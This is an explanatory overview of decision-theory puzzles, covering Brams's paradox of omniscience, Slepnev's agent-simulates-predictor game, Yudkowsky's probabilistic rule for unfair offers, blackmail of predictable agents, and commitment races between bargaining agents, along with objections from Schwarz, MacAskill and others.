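In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams imagines a person playing against a superior being that always knows what the person will choose. In some games, if the person knows the being has this ability, he gets his best outcome and the being does not get its own. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

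Brams finds the paradox in six of the 78 different two-by-two games in which both players rank all four outcomes without ties. In these six, neither player has a dominant option, and there are two equilibria, each giving a different player their best outcome. Each player can hold out for their favourite equilibrium or give way. The table lists the games that fit this description, with the predicted player's payoff first.

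| | Both give way | Only the predictor gives way | Only the predicted player gives way | Both hold out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1, 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Third game | 2, 2 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Fourth game | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Fifth game | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Sixth game | 2, 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. If one of them can predict where the other will go, the predictable one gets to choose the place. With the payoffs in the table, holding out is better in this game at any accuracy p, and in the other five games when p is above 1/2. Chicken is the worst of the six for the predictor, which gets its second-worst outcome there and its second-best in the rest. Swapping the players' roles in the last three games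 doesn't remove the paradox, because the predictable player still gets 4.

Brams mentions two more games in which the predictor does worse than the person it predicts, though the person gets only his second-best outcome. Each game has another outcome that both players would prefer, but they can't reach it. If the predictor foresaw the person making the choice that leads there, it would switch to an option that is even better for itself and much worse for him. The person foresees this and chooses something safer.

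Brams's solution is to change the rules so that the players' choices settle only a starting position, from which they can take turns moving. In the five games other than Chicken, the player who is worse off at one equilibrium can reach the other by moving through an outcome that is bad for both. In Chicken, the outcome where both swerve can become stable. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, replies that the paradox has no solution in normal games, and that omniscience is not the only divine attribute that can be a handicap in them. This seems right if each player chooses only once. Brams has shown that omniscience is less of a handicap in a different game, but this helps a predictor only if it can make the other player play that game.

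### Slepnev's game

Vladimir Slepnev posted a similar game on LessWrong in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein retell it. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an artificial agent that can simulate the human perfectly and follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory.

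The human knows little about the theory, but he has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. So he writes 9 and gets $9, and the better predictor gets $1. (Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.)

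Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, including 5 and 5. As in Chicken, the predictable player gets to pick the equilibrium, and this can work even if the prediction is imperfect. Suppose the human is choosing between 5 and 9, and the agent always writes 10 minus the number it predicts he will write. Writing 5 guarantees him $5. Writing 9 gets him $9 if the agent predicts it correctly and nothing otherwise, so 9 is better on average when the probability of a correct prediction is above 5/9, or about 56%.

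This result assumes that the agent gives its best response to whatever it foresees, so it takes the human's 9 as fixed and writes the number that pays most against it. An agent with the same foresight could instead always write 5, and a human who knew its rule would write 5 too. Giving the best response to a forecast makes the predictor win in matching pennies because that response hurts the other player, but in Slepnev's game the best response to a greedy number lets the greedy player get the amount he wrote.

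Updateless choice doesn't protect the agent here, because it only sets aside what the agent has observed, and the agent learns the human's number by proving what it will be. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the theory that goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and looks for a proof that some policy would achieve each one. The human's reasoning is a fixed process that ends in 9, so the agent can prove that writing 1 would earn it $1 and can't prove that any policy would earn more.

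The title of Slepnev's post, "Agent simulates predictor", is now the name of a more general problem. In a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of how such agents decide. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it works out what is in the opaque box before choosing. It then takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. The predictor can foresee this without a simulation and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor might have taken only the opaque box and received $1 million.

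Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent. A commenter in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) thinks this is no stranger than Schelling's observation that having more options can harm a player. Another commenter points out that the human would do just as well by showing his number and leaving the room. These comparisons explain why the predictor loses, but they don't show that a good predictor has to accept the loss.

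### Declining to look, or refusing to give way

The agent could decide not to simulate the human and write 5. This helps only if the human knows about it. If he still expects the agent to simulate him, he writes 9 and both get nothing. Convincing him is also hard, because an agent that can simulate him in secret has a reason to. If he has written 9, simulating him lets the agent earn $1 instead of nothing.

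A player might also refuse to play. One commenter in the 2015 discussion concludes from the paradox of omniscience that God, if there is one, doesn't play Chicken, but adds that someone who is merely very good at predicting may have no better option than to play.

The agent could also look but not give way, writing 5 whatever it foresees. Let q be the probability that the human's number depends on this policy, in which case the policy leads him to write 5. Otherwise he writes 9. Refusing to give way earns the agent 5q dollars on average, while giving way earns $1, so refusing is better when q is above 1/5.

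Refusing to give way is riskier in Chicken. Against a predictor that is right with probability q and swerves when it expects a refusal, refusing averages 3q + (1 − q), which is better than the 2 from giving way when q is above 1/2. If a crash is worth −10 instead of 1, q has to be above 12/13, or about 92%. A predictor could also copy the move it foresees, so that a driver who swerves gets 3 and a driver who goes straight crashes.

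The human in Slepnev's game can't simulate the agent, but his number can still depend on its policy. He already relies on the agent giving the best response to what it foresees, which he inferred from what he had heard about agents of this kind. He could just as well have heard that they never settle for less than half, a policy simple enough to learn without understanding the rest of the agent. If the code is public, the agent could also provide a proof that it will refuse less than half, since checking a proof usually takes much less work than finding one.

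In each of these cases, the human learns how the agent generally behaves before he picks his number. An agent that usually gives way gains nothing by refusing this once, because the human has already written 9. At most, future opponents might learn something from the refusal, but that is an ordinary reputation effect and doesn't depend on prediction.

Some opponents' demands don't depend on the agent's policy. If the other player is a program that always writes 9, refusing costs $1 and doesn't change the program. But someone may have written the program because they expected others to give way to it. *Ultimatum game* (2016), which sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's approach to bargaining, therefore treats a robot designed to demand $9 differently from a field that happens to yield a poor harvest, because refusing the robot can discourage people from building more like it, while refusing the harvest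 only wastes grain.

### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Causal and evidential decision theorists would accept $1, because the offer has already been made and $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this will offer $1. A responder who refuses everything below $5 avoids this, but gets nothing from a proposer who honestly thinks that $4.99 is fair.

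Yudkowsky proposes accepting an unfair offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than a fair offer would. If an equal split is fair and the proposer demands d dollars, where d is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/d.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts with probability just under | Proposer averages just under | Responder averages about |
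|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $5 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $5 | $0.56 |

The responder should lower its probability of accepting a little further as demands grow, so that a greedier proposer earns less on average. *Ultimatum game* uses 83% for a demand of $6, which gives the proposer an average of $4.98, and at most 55% for a robot that insists on $9, which gives the robot an average of at most $4.95.

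An early version of the idea, in Yudkowsky's forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), did not use probabilities. Its example is four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and full defection gives each 8. A player who thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives it 11 and the other player 13, since accepting would reward others for claiming that they deserve more. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player, because the other player also gets less than 12. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalised this by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

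The best-known statement of the probabilistic rule is in Yudkowsky's online novel *planecrash*, where children divide twelve sweets and accept a 7:5 split with a probability slightly below 6/7. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes the passage with the numbers changed to fit ten dollars. In the passage, the responder does not try to destroy everything the proposer hoped to gain, because the unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

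The same rule works in Slepnev's game. When the agent foresees a 9, it writes 1 with probability 55% and otherwise writes 5. The human then averages $4.95 from writing 9, so he does better by writing 5. If he doesn't know the policy and writes 9, the agent still averages 55 cents, whereas a flat refusal would get it nothing. The policy is therefore better than always giving way if the chance that the human's number depends on it is above about 10%, compared with about 20% for a flat refusal.

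Suppose the fair outcome in Chicken is for both drivers to swerve. A predictor that foresees the other driver going straight should swerve with probability just under 2/3, or just under 13/14 if the payoff from a crash is −10, because a worse crash needs to happen less often to deter the other driver. The predictor must also swerve when it foresees the other driver swerving, even though going straight would give it 4 instead of 3. Otherwise the other driver would get only 2 for swerving and would have less reason to do so.

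The random choice has to be unpredictable, as in matching pennies. A greedy player who could foresee the choice would demand $9 whenever the agent was going to accept and $5 otherwise.

### Do people already do this?

*Ultimatum game* reports experiments in which people accepted 96% of $5 offers, 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers, 27% of $2 offers and 20% of $1 offers. Against these responders, a proposer averages $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $3.15 by offering $3. Proposers therefore don't gain on average by offering less than half, as Yudkowsky's rule requires, but people punish very low offers much more than the rule does. People who did well on a test of careful reasoning were easier to exploit. They accepted 92% of $4 offers, so a proposer averaged $5.52 by offering them $4, compared with $4.95 by offering $5.

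People are also far more likely to accept $2 when they know the proposer couldn't have offered more, so they seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as the amount. This fits a policy meant to influence proposers, but it also fits anger at being treated badly. The experiments don't show that proposers predict any particular responder's policy.

### Objections to the proposal

*Ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal decision theory. The rule also takes the fair split as given. Suppose each player sincerely thinks it deserves $6. A responder following the rule then accepts an equal split with a probability just under 4/5, which keeps the proposer's expected payoff just below the $4 the responder thinks the proposer deserves. Both players get nothing in about a fifth of such games, though neither was trying to exploit the other.

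Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can always avoid waste and also give players no reason to lie about what they want. Yudkowsky's rule allows some waste to remove the reason to lie. In reply to the 2013 post, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player gets what the other thinks it deserves. Suppose I think an equal split is fair and you think you deserve $6. You get $5, I get $4, and only $1 is lost. Under Yudkowsky's rule you would still average about $5, but I would average $3.33. A commenter objects that under Armstrong's rule, my view of what is fair affects only your payoff. I could claim that you deserve almost nothing at no loss to myself, so even slight spite would ruin the arrangement.

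Yudkowsky's rule may also fail to deter low offers if some other responders accept them more often. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 70%, which gives a proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 instead accepts $3 with probability 90%, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3 than by offering $5. The other responders would then have to refuse $3 more often to deter it.

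To work out how often to refuse, the responder also needs to know how bad a refusal would be for the proposer, which depends on the proposer's other opportunities. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that refusing an unfair price doesn't deter the other side if they can get the same deal from someone else. If a proposer who demands $9 can try a second responder after a refusal, and each responder accepts with probability 55%, the proposer averages about $7.18.

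A greedy player can also adopt a fixed policy and ignore the responder's. The section on commitment races covers what happens when both players commit this way.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) looks for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. The agenda is mainly about conflict between AI systems, but the ultimatum game can illustrate the idea. Suppose the players agree beforehand that a refusal will leave them with $1 each instead of nothing. At the old 55% acceptance rate, a demand for $9 would now average $5.40 and be worth making. If the responder lowers the acceptance rate to just under 50%, the proposer again averages just under $5, and the responder averages $1 instead of 55 cents. DiGiovanni warns that players may not adopt arrangements that would benefit everyone, because some may already have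 made commitments that rule them out.

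## Blackmail of an agent whose refusal can be foreseen

Refusing blackmail leaves the victim, and often the blackmailer, worse off than if they had never met, whereas a player who rejects an unfair share of ten dollars is no worse off than when he started. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the outcome depends on whether the blackmailer expects a refusal.

An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict its choices perfectly. She writes a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus would stay inactive for a day, and the agent could stop it only by wiring her $100 million. The researcher hates risk, so she will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

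Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million, and so does an EDT agent. The researcher can see this in the code, so she releases the virus. If the code shows that the agent would refuse, she doesn't release it, and the agent loses nothing. Soares and Fallenstein call this *counterfactual blackmail*, because the refusal that protects the agent never has to happen. A CDT agent would choose to bind itself to refuse before the researcher got the code, while an updateless agent refuses without having bound itself.

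EDT agents have a further weakness. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She asks for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't. Her message explains this rule. An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because paying is proof that there is no scandal. On average, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't affect the scandal. The researcher can't affect it either, so her request isn't a threat.

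### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

Suppose the researcher is wrong about each kind of agent with probability e. She then threatens an agent that would pay with probability 1 − e, and one that would refuse with probability e. The expected losses, in millions of dollars, are:

- for an agent that would pay: 100(1 − e)
- for an agent that would refuse: 150e

Refusing is the better policy when 150e < 100(1 − e), that is, when e is below 0.4.

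| Error rate | Average loss if the agent would pay | Average loss if it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 million | $1.5 million |
| 10% | $90 million | $15 million |
| 40% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $75 million |

The researcher gains $100 million from a payment and loses $150 million from a refusal, so she profits on average from a threat only if the chance of payment is above 60%. The accuracy she needs in her forecasts depends on how common payers are. With a 10% error rate, she profits from threatening the agents she expects to pay as long as more than one in seven of all agents would pay. If more than about 93% would pay, she does best to threaten everyone, including those she expects to refuse. Being predictable then doesn't protect a lone refuser, who loses $150 million instead of the $100 million lost by paying.

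For a demand D backed by a harm H, refusing is the better policy when e is below D/(D + H), so small demands are harder to resist. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which a blackmailer wants $1,000 and the harm would be $1,000,000. She always threatens agents that would pay, and threatens agents that would refuse only by mistake. If she makes this mistake 0.09% of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average and a payer loses $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. It does so even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged it. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, which its own figures show to be a misprint.)

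Accuracy can therefore hurt a blackmailer, as it hurts the predictor in Chicken. If the victim follows the better policy, a researcher who threatens a $150 million loss can demand up to about $16.7 million when her error rate is 10%, but only about $1.5 million when it is 1%.

### When the blackmailer has the original code

A CDT agent could protect itself by changing its own code before anyone reads it. In what Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, however, the researcher already has a copy of the original code. Before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to modify itself so that it will refuse. She knows about this chance and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will take it.

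The agent would do best to be one that takes the chance to make itself unable to pay. But a CDT agent reasons that changing itself now can't affect what its old code implies. If the old code implies that it will refuse, the researcher will leave it alone whether or not it changes. If the old code implies that it will pay, the virus is coming, and the change will raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. The agent concludes that the change can only hurt it, and declines. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT agent that is sure the threat is coming would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the change.

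Soares and Fallenstein use this case to answer the suggestion that a capable agent would repair its own decision theory. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will start to take account of predictions caused by its new code, but not of predictions based on its old code. An updateless agent that still counts only what its choices cause can handle ordinary counterfactual blackmail, but not this version. The agent must also recognise that the researcher's model of its old code will reach the same conclusion about the change as it does. FDT is meant to make the agent recognise this, but still lacks a rule for deciding what else would differ if the agent's reasoning reached another conclusion.

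People may have little to fear from retro blackmail. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has been predicting our past selves in enough detail to tell whether we would later commit to refusing.

### Objections once the threat has arrived

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a journal and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep it secret for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, and you know that you will never face a similar situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane because you are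 already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

One reply in the comments is that FDT accounts for the blackmailer's mistakes. If ruin is as bad as losing $100,000, you should pay the $1 if the blackmailer wrongly threatens more than about one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz answers that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar. He is right, so a defender of FDT has to accept that conclusion.

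The two sides also measure success differently. Suppose 1,000 agents that would refuse and 1,000 that would pay each encounter the virus researcher, whose predictions are wrong 1% of the time. She threatens about ten of the refusers, who lose $1.5 billion in total, and about 990 of the payers, who lose $99 billion. Schwarz accepts that refusers often do better in such comparisons, but he thinks we should judge a decision theory by how well its followers do in the situations they face, however they got there. Each of the ten threatened refusers would have saved $50 million by paying.

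Another reply, passed on by a commenter, is that you may be the version of the victim that the blackmailer imagines to make her forecast. Schwarz is sure that he is real and sees no argument for thinking otherwise. But if the forecast came from a simulation detailed enough to have the victim's thoughts, Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem would apply. A threatened agent that sees a 50% chance that it is the simulation should expect to gain by refusing, because refusing saves the real agent $100 million if it is the simulation and costs an extra $50 million if it is real. Even a CDT agent should then refuse, provided it cares about the real agent's money. The argument doesn't apply if the blackmailer only reads the agent's code or judges its character.

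The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar objection without a blackmailer. In his Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she predicted that you would take Right. She would have put no bomb there if she had predicted Left. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you are the last person alive, so nobody will learn from your choice. Functional decision theory recommends Left, since an agent disposed to take Left almost always finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must recommend the option with the better outcome when you know for certain what each option will bring.

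Abram Demski, who has co-written work on updateless choice, replies in the comments that the agent is like a gambler who was right to take a bet at excellent odds, even though he lost. By the calculation made before the prediction, taking Left is better unless dying is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Another commenter notes that we aren't told what the predictor's simulation of you saw. If it saw an empty Left box, what you do on seeing a bomb didn't affect the prediction, and FDT also recommends Right.

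Demski's reply explains why someone would want to be disposed to take Left. MacAskill can accept that and still deny that taking Left is rational for someone who knows the bomb is there. He proposes using CDT to assess acts and character separately. On this view, it can be right to pay a blackmailer and also right to become someone who wouldn't pay.

### Pride, penalties and past commitments

Schwarz thinks a simpler way to build an agent that resists blackmail is to change what it wants. A proud victim who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit will refuse under causal decision theory (CDT). In the virus case, submitting would have to feel as bad as losing a further $50 million. A commenter objects that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. The objection matters for an account of what rationality requires, but much less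 if the aim is only to build agents that blackmailers leave alone.

Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, suggests how an agent could give itself a motive to refuse blackmail. A plain policy of refusing is not enough, because the agent would gain by dropping it when a threat arrived. Pruss therefore imagines an agent that can make outcomes worse for itself but never better, for instance by building a robot that will hurt it if it pays. After a threat, the agent would like to remove this penalty but can't. It could add a penalty for refusing, which would make it pay, but paying would hurt just as much. Promises may work similarly if breaking one makes a person's life go worse.

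The penalty must be in place before the blackmailer makes her forecast. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent would decline to build the robot for the same reason it declines to change its code.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* also distinguishes refusing blackmail from choosing rationally. It recommends committing now to act in each future situation as you would have wanted to commit to acting beforehand. If a blackmailer later threatens you by mistake, you refuse out of loyalty to that commitment, while admitting that paying would be the rational choice. Schwarz similarly argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that someone who has truly bound himself no longer makes decisions and only carries out a plan.

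Schwarz doubts, however, that a general commitment of this kind necessarily benefits the agent. He imagines a demon who puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. People committed to taking one box there do worse with this demon. A blackmailer's friend could likewise give money only to people who would pay blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares call such cases unfair because the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, but they have no precise definition of fairness. A commenter answers more practically that people often reward others for being trustworthy and hardly ever punish them for it. The value of a disposition to refuse depends on how likely the agent is to meet people who reward it or people who punish it.

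### A blackmailer who ignores the forecast

Suppose the researcher publicly commits to releasing the virus whatever she expects the agent to do. If nothing about the agent influenced that decision, even an updateless agent should pay, because it would lose $100 million by paying and $150 million by refusing.

But the researcher also loses $150 million if the agent refuses, so binding herself is worthwhile only if she is more than 60% confident that the agent will pay. She may have studied the agent first. Let s be the probability that she would not have bound herself against an agent she expected to refuse even after she bound herself. Refusing loses 150(1 − s) million dollars on average and paying loses 100 million, so refusing is the better policy when s is above 1/3. This probability should be low for a program that sends everybody the same threat, and high for a blackmailer who chose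 her victim carefully.

The blackmailer could also commit to threatening only some of the agents she expects to refuse. Suppose she always threatens agents she expects to pay and deliberately threatens one in ten of those she expects to refuse. An agent that takes this rule as given does better by paying any demand below $15 million. But if she adopts the rule because she expects agents to take it as given, she has no reason to adopt it against an agent known to refuse anyway. She might in turn adopt it without checking how the agent would respond, which leads to a race to commit first.

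### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

An agent that could estimate how the other side's behaviour depends on the agent's policy would not need a definition of blackmail. Someone who adopts a simple rule such as "never give in to threats", or who builds Pruss's robot, does need one, because they have to decide in advance which demands the rule covers. The usual way to define blackmail is to compare what the other side says it will do with some baseline.

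One possible baseline for telling threats from hard bargaining is what would happen if the two sides had no dealings. The virus leaves the agent worse off than that, so it is a threat. A buyer who won't pay more than $16,000 for a house is only bargaining hard, because the seller still has the house if they don't agree. This baseline is hard to apply to people who already depend on each other, such as a married couple.

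Another test is what the other side would do if it knew that its demand would fail. The researcher would keep her virus to herself. An employee who says she will leave unless she gets a raise isn't making a threat if she has a better offer elsewhere, because she would leave anyway, but she is if leaving would make her worse off. This test also counts many hard bargains as threats. A player who demands $9 out of $10, but would settle for $5 if the other player were known to refuse the higher demand, is using the possibility of a refusal in much the same way as the researcher. The difference is that a failed bargain leaves both sides where they started.

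A third baseline is what people expect of each other, or what they owe each other. A commenter in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* argues for it with two examples. A wife who wants a divorce and would go through with it can legitimately let her husband pay her to stay faithful. Selling food to a starving family is extortion if they are so poor that the seller ought to give it to them. The food seller leaves the family better off than if he didn't exist, so the first baseline would count his demand as an offer. The moral baseline fits many people's judgment better, but two sides who disagree about what they owe each other will also disagree about which of them is the blackmailer. Yudkowsky's rule for the ultimatum game has the same problem, since the players can disagree about what is fair.

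### The paradoxes of deterrence

A victim known to refuse implicitly threatens to let both himself and the blackmailer suffer if he is blackmailed. Philosophers had already studied such threats in connection with nuclear weapons. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka considers a country that can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, though retaliating would kill many innocent people and do no good. Kavka argues that forming the intention can be right even though carrying it out would be wrong. He adds that a rational and good person may be unable to form the intention, as in his later toxin puzzle, and might have to corrupt himself to do so.

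Refusing blackmail raises the same problem about intentions, because in both cases the intention is useful only as long as nobody tests it. The moral stakes are much lower, at least when the harm falls only on the victim and the blackmailer. Threats also differ from promises under Gauthier's later test. The hitchhiker should keep his promise and pay the driver, but a victim who receives a threat by mistake should abandon his policy of refusing and give in, since refusing would cost him $150 million, whereas without the policy he would have paid only $100 million.

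*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes an extreme case in which two people on a desert island can read each other's dispositions. One makes himself a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats even if doing so kills him, and tries to enslave the other by threatening him with a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This works until the threat-fulfiller briefly forgets the other's disposition and demands a coconut, and both will die if the threat-ignorer refuses.

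Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but that it is irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. An updateless agent would refuse if lapses like the one behind this threat were rare enough to make the policy worth the risk. The same reasoning can support becoming a threat-fulfiller, who would have gained a slave if the other person had not become a threat-ignorer. Each disposition is useful against someone who gives way, but if a threat-fulfiller threatens a threat-ignorer, both die.

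## Commitment races: two bargainers who each try to bind themselves first

A *commitment race* is a contest in which each player tries to bind itself before taking account of the other's commitment. Parfit's islanders can read each other, so whoever chooses a disposition second knows what the other has chosen. In a commitment race, both players may bind themselves without that knowledge. A few people had worried about such races since 2009, and Kokotajlo set out the argument in a general form in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

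### Why it pays to commit in ignorance

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their options, regardless of how those options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will give in to any threat it believes unless it has a reputation to protect. In Chicken, the first driver to throw his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to throw out his wheel before he sees what the other has done, and if both do, they crash.

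Suppose two players each demand a share of $10. Each gets what it demands unless the demands add up to more than $10, in which case both get nothing. Each player thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will foresee its demand and take whatever is left, and a 40% chance that the other has already settled on $5. Demanding $5 guarantees $5, while demanding $9 yields 0.6 × $9 = $5.40 on average. So both demand $9, and they get nothing because their demands total $18.

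Each player calculated correctly from what it believed. A fight always looks wasteful afterwards, but the risk of one can still be worth taking beforehand. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, uses this distinction against the idea that very capable agents would never fight because fighting is wasteful. A more damaging fight makes the risk less attractive but doesn't rule out taking it. If a failed bargain cost each player $10 instead of leaving it with nothing, demanding $9 would be worthwhile only for a player more than 79% confident that the other would give way.

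The players would do better as a group if they learned about each other before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least about which commitments are wise. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't bind herself to do it. An AI system might be able to bind itself by changing its own code, and could then prove to others that it had. Kokotajlo also thinks some AI systems would be harder to retaliate against than people are and would have less reason to care about their reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

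### First in the order of reasoning

The bargainer who counts as first is the one whose demand doesn't depend on the other's, even if she acts later. Suppose Bob works out in January what Alice will demand in June, then seals his own demand in an envelope. In June, Alice writes down $9 without considering Bob. Bob acted five months earlier, but he demanded only $1 because his demand depended on hers. The human in Slepnev's game gets $9 from a much better predictor for the same reason.

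The outcome depends on how much each agent has learned about the other by the point in its reasoning when it commits. An agent that thinks for longer may choose a better policy, but it may also work out what the other will demand and adapt to that demand. A race can therefore push agents to commit before they have thought enough.

An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because however late it bargains, it can ignore whatever would weaken its position and still use everything else it has learned. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent some careless commitments, such as one that an agent made only because it had never heard of a fairer way to split things, but he doubts that it would end the race. If two updateless agents meet, neither lets its demand depend on the other's, so they are back in a game of Chicken where both choose at once. With the payoffs from the earlier section,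 going straight is better for a driver who thinks the other is more than 50% likely to swerve. If two updateless drivers each start out 60% confident that the other will swerve, both go straight and crash, even if each could have learned in time what the other was going to do.

An agent also has to decide when to become updateless. Kokotajlo compares this step to making many commitments at once, so the pressure to commit early applies to it too. But no real agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows before taking this step. In 2024, Martín Soto argued that updateless choice doesn't remove the trade-off between committing early and learning more first, because the learning that helps an agent pick a good policy also gives others a way to influence it.

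### Two standards of fairness

A commitment race can end badly even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think about commitment races for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and fight an all-out war.

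The *Nash bargaining solution* and the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* are both standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best agreement that gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for.

The two solutions often coincide, but a small change to the problem can make them differ. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and a rule caps Bob's share at two thirds, or about $6.67. The Nash solution is still $5 each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is larger than the product for any other split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $6 and Bob $4, since each then gets 60% of their maximum possible share. If Alice goes by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob by the Nash solution, she thinks her fair share is $6 and he insists on $5 for himself.

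| | Alice's average | Bob's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives way | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| Alice demands $6, Bob sometimes refuses | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| Bob demands $5, Alice sometimes refuses | $4 | $4 | $2 |

If both demands are rigid, Alice and Bob lose everything over a difference of one dollar. Only one of them has to be flexible to reduce this loss. If Bob applies Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, they lose about a sixth of the money on average, and if Alice applies it instead, they lose about a fifth.

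The rule also helps when failure is worse than getting nothing. If a failed bargain costs each of them $10, Bob needs to refuse a demand for $6 only slightly more than one time in 16. Each refusal leaves them $30 worse off in total than a deal would, so the average loss is still about $1.88, but two rigid demands would lose them the full $30 for certain.

### Would sensible agents race at all?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. Committing a year earlier to $6 wouldn't raise Alice's average against Bob's rule. If everyone refused in this way, no one would gain by committing first.

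Wei Dai, who proposed the original version of updateless decision theory, is less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he believes others have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but nobody knows how to turn this into a general theory of choice. Wei Dai thinks the answer might be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agrees that he doesn't know how to resolve the underlying difficulty and says he was describing what a solution would have to look like.

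DiGiovanni explains why a fair demand backed by proportionate refusals may not solve the problem. The policy works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if other players choose their demands in response to it. But the player who adopts it didn't base that choice on the other players' demands, because doing so would have let them exploit it. The other players may reason in the same way, and bet that most opponents will yield to a demand that can no longer change.

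Two agents who share a good decision theory might still make incompatible demands, because they start with different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet or use different shortcuts to approximate what the theory recommends. Yudkowsky argues partly by analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he suspected that two rational players could do better than defect and looked for a way. DiGiovanni thinks the analogy is weak because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma agree that mutual cooperation would be better than mutual defection and only need a way to get there, whereas bargainers want different outcomes.

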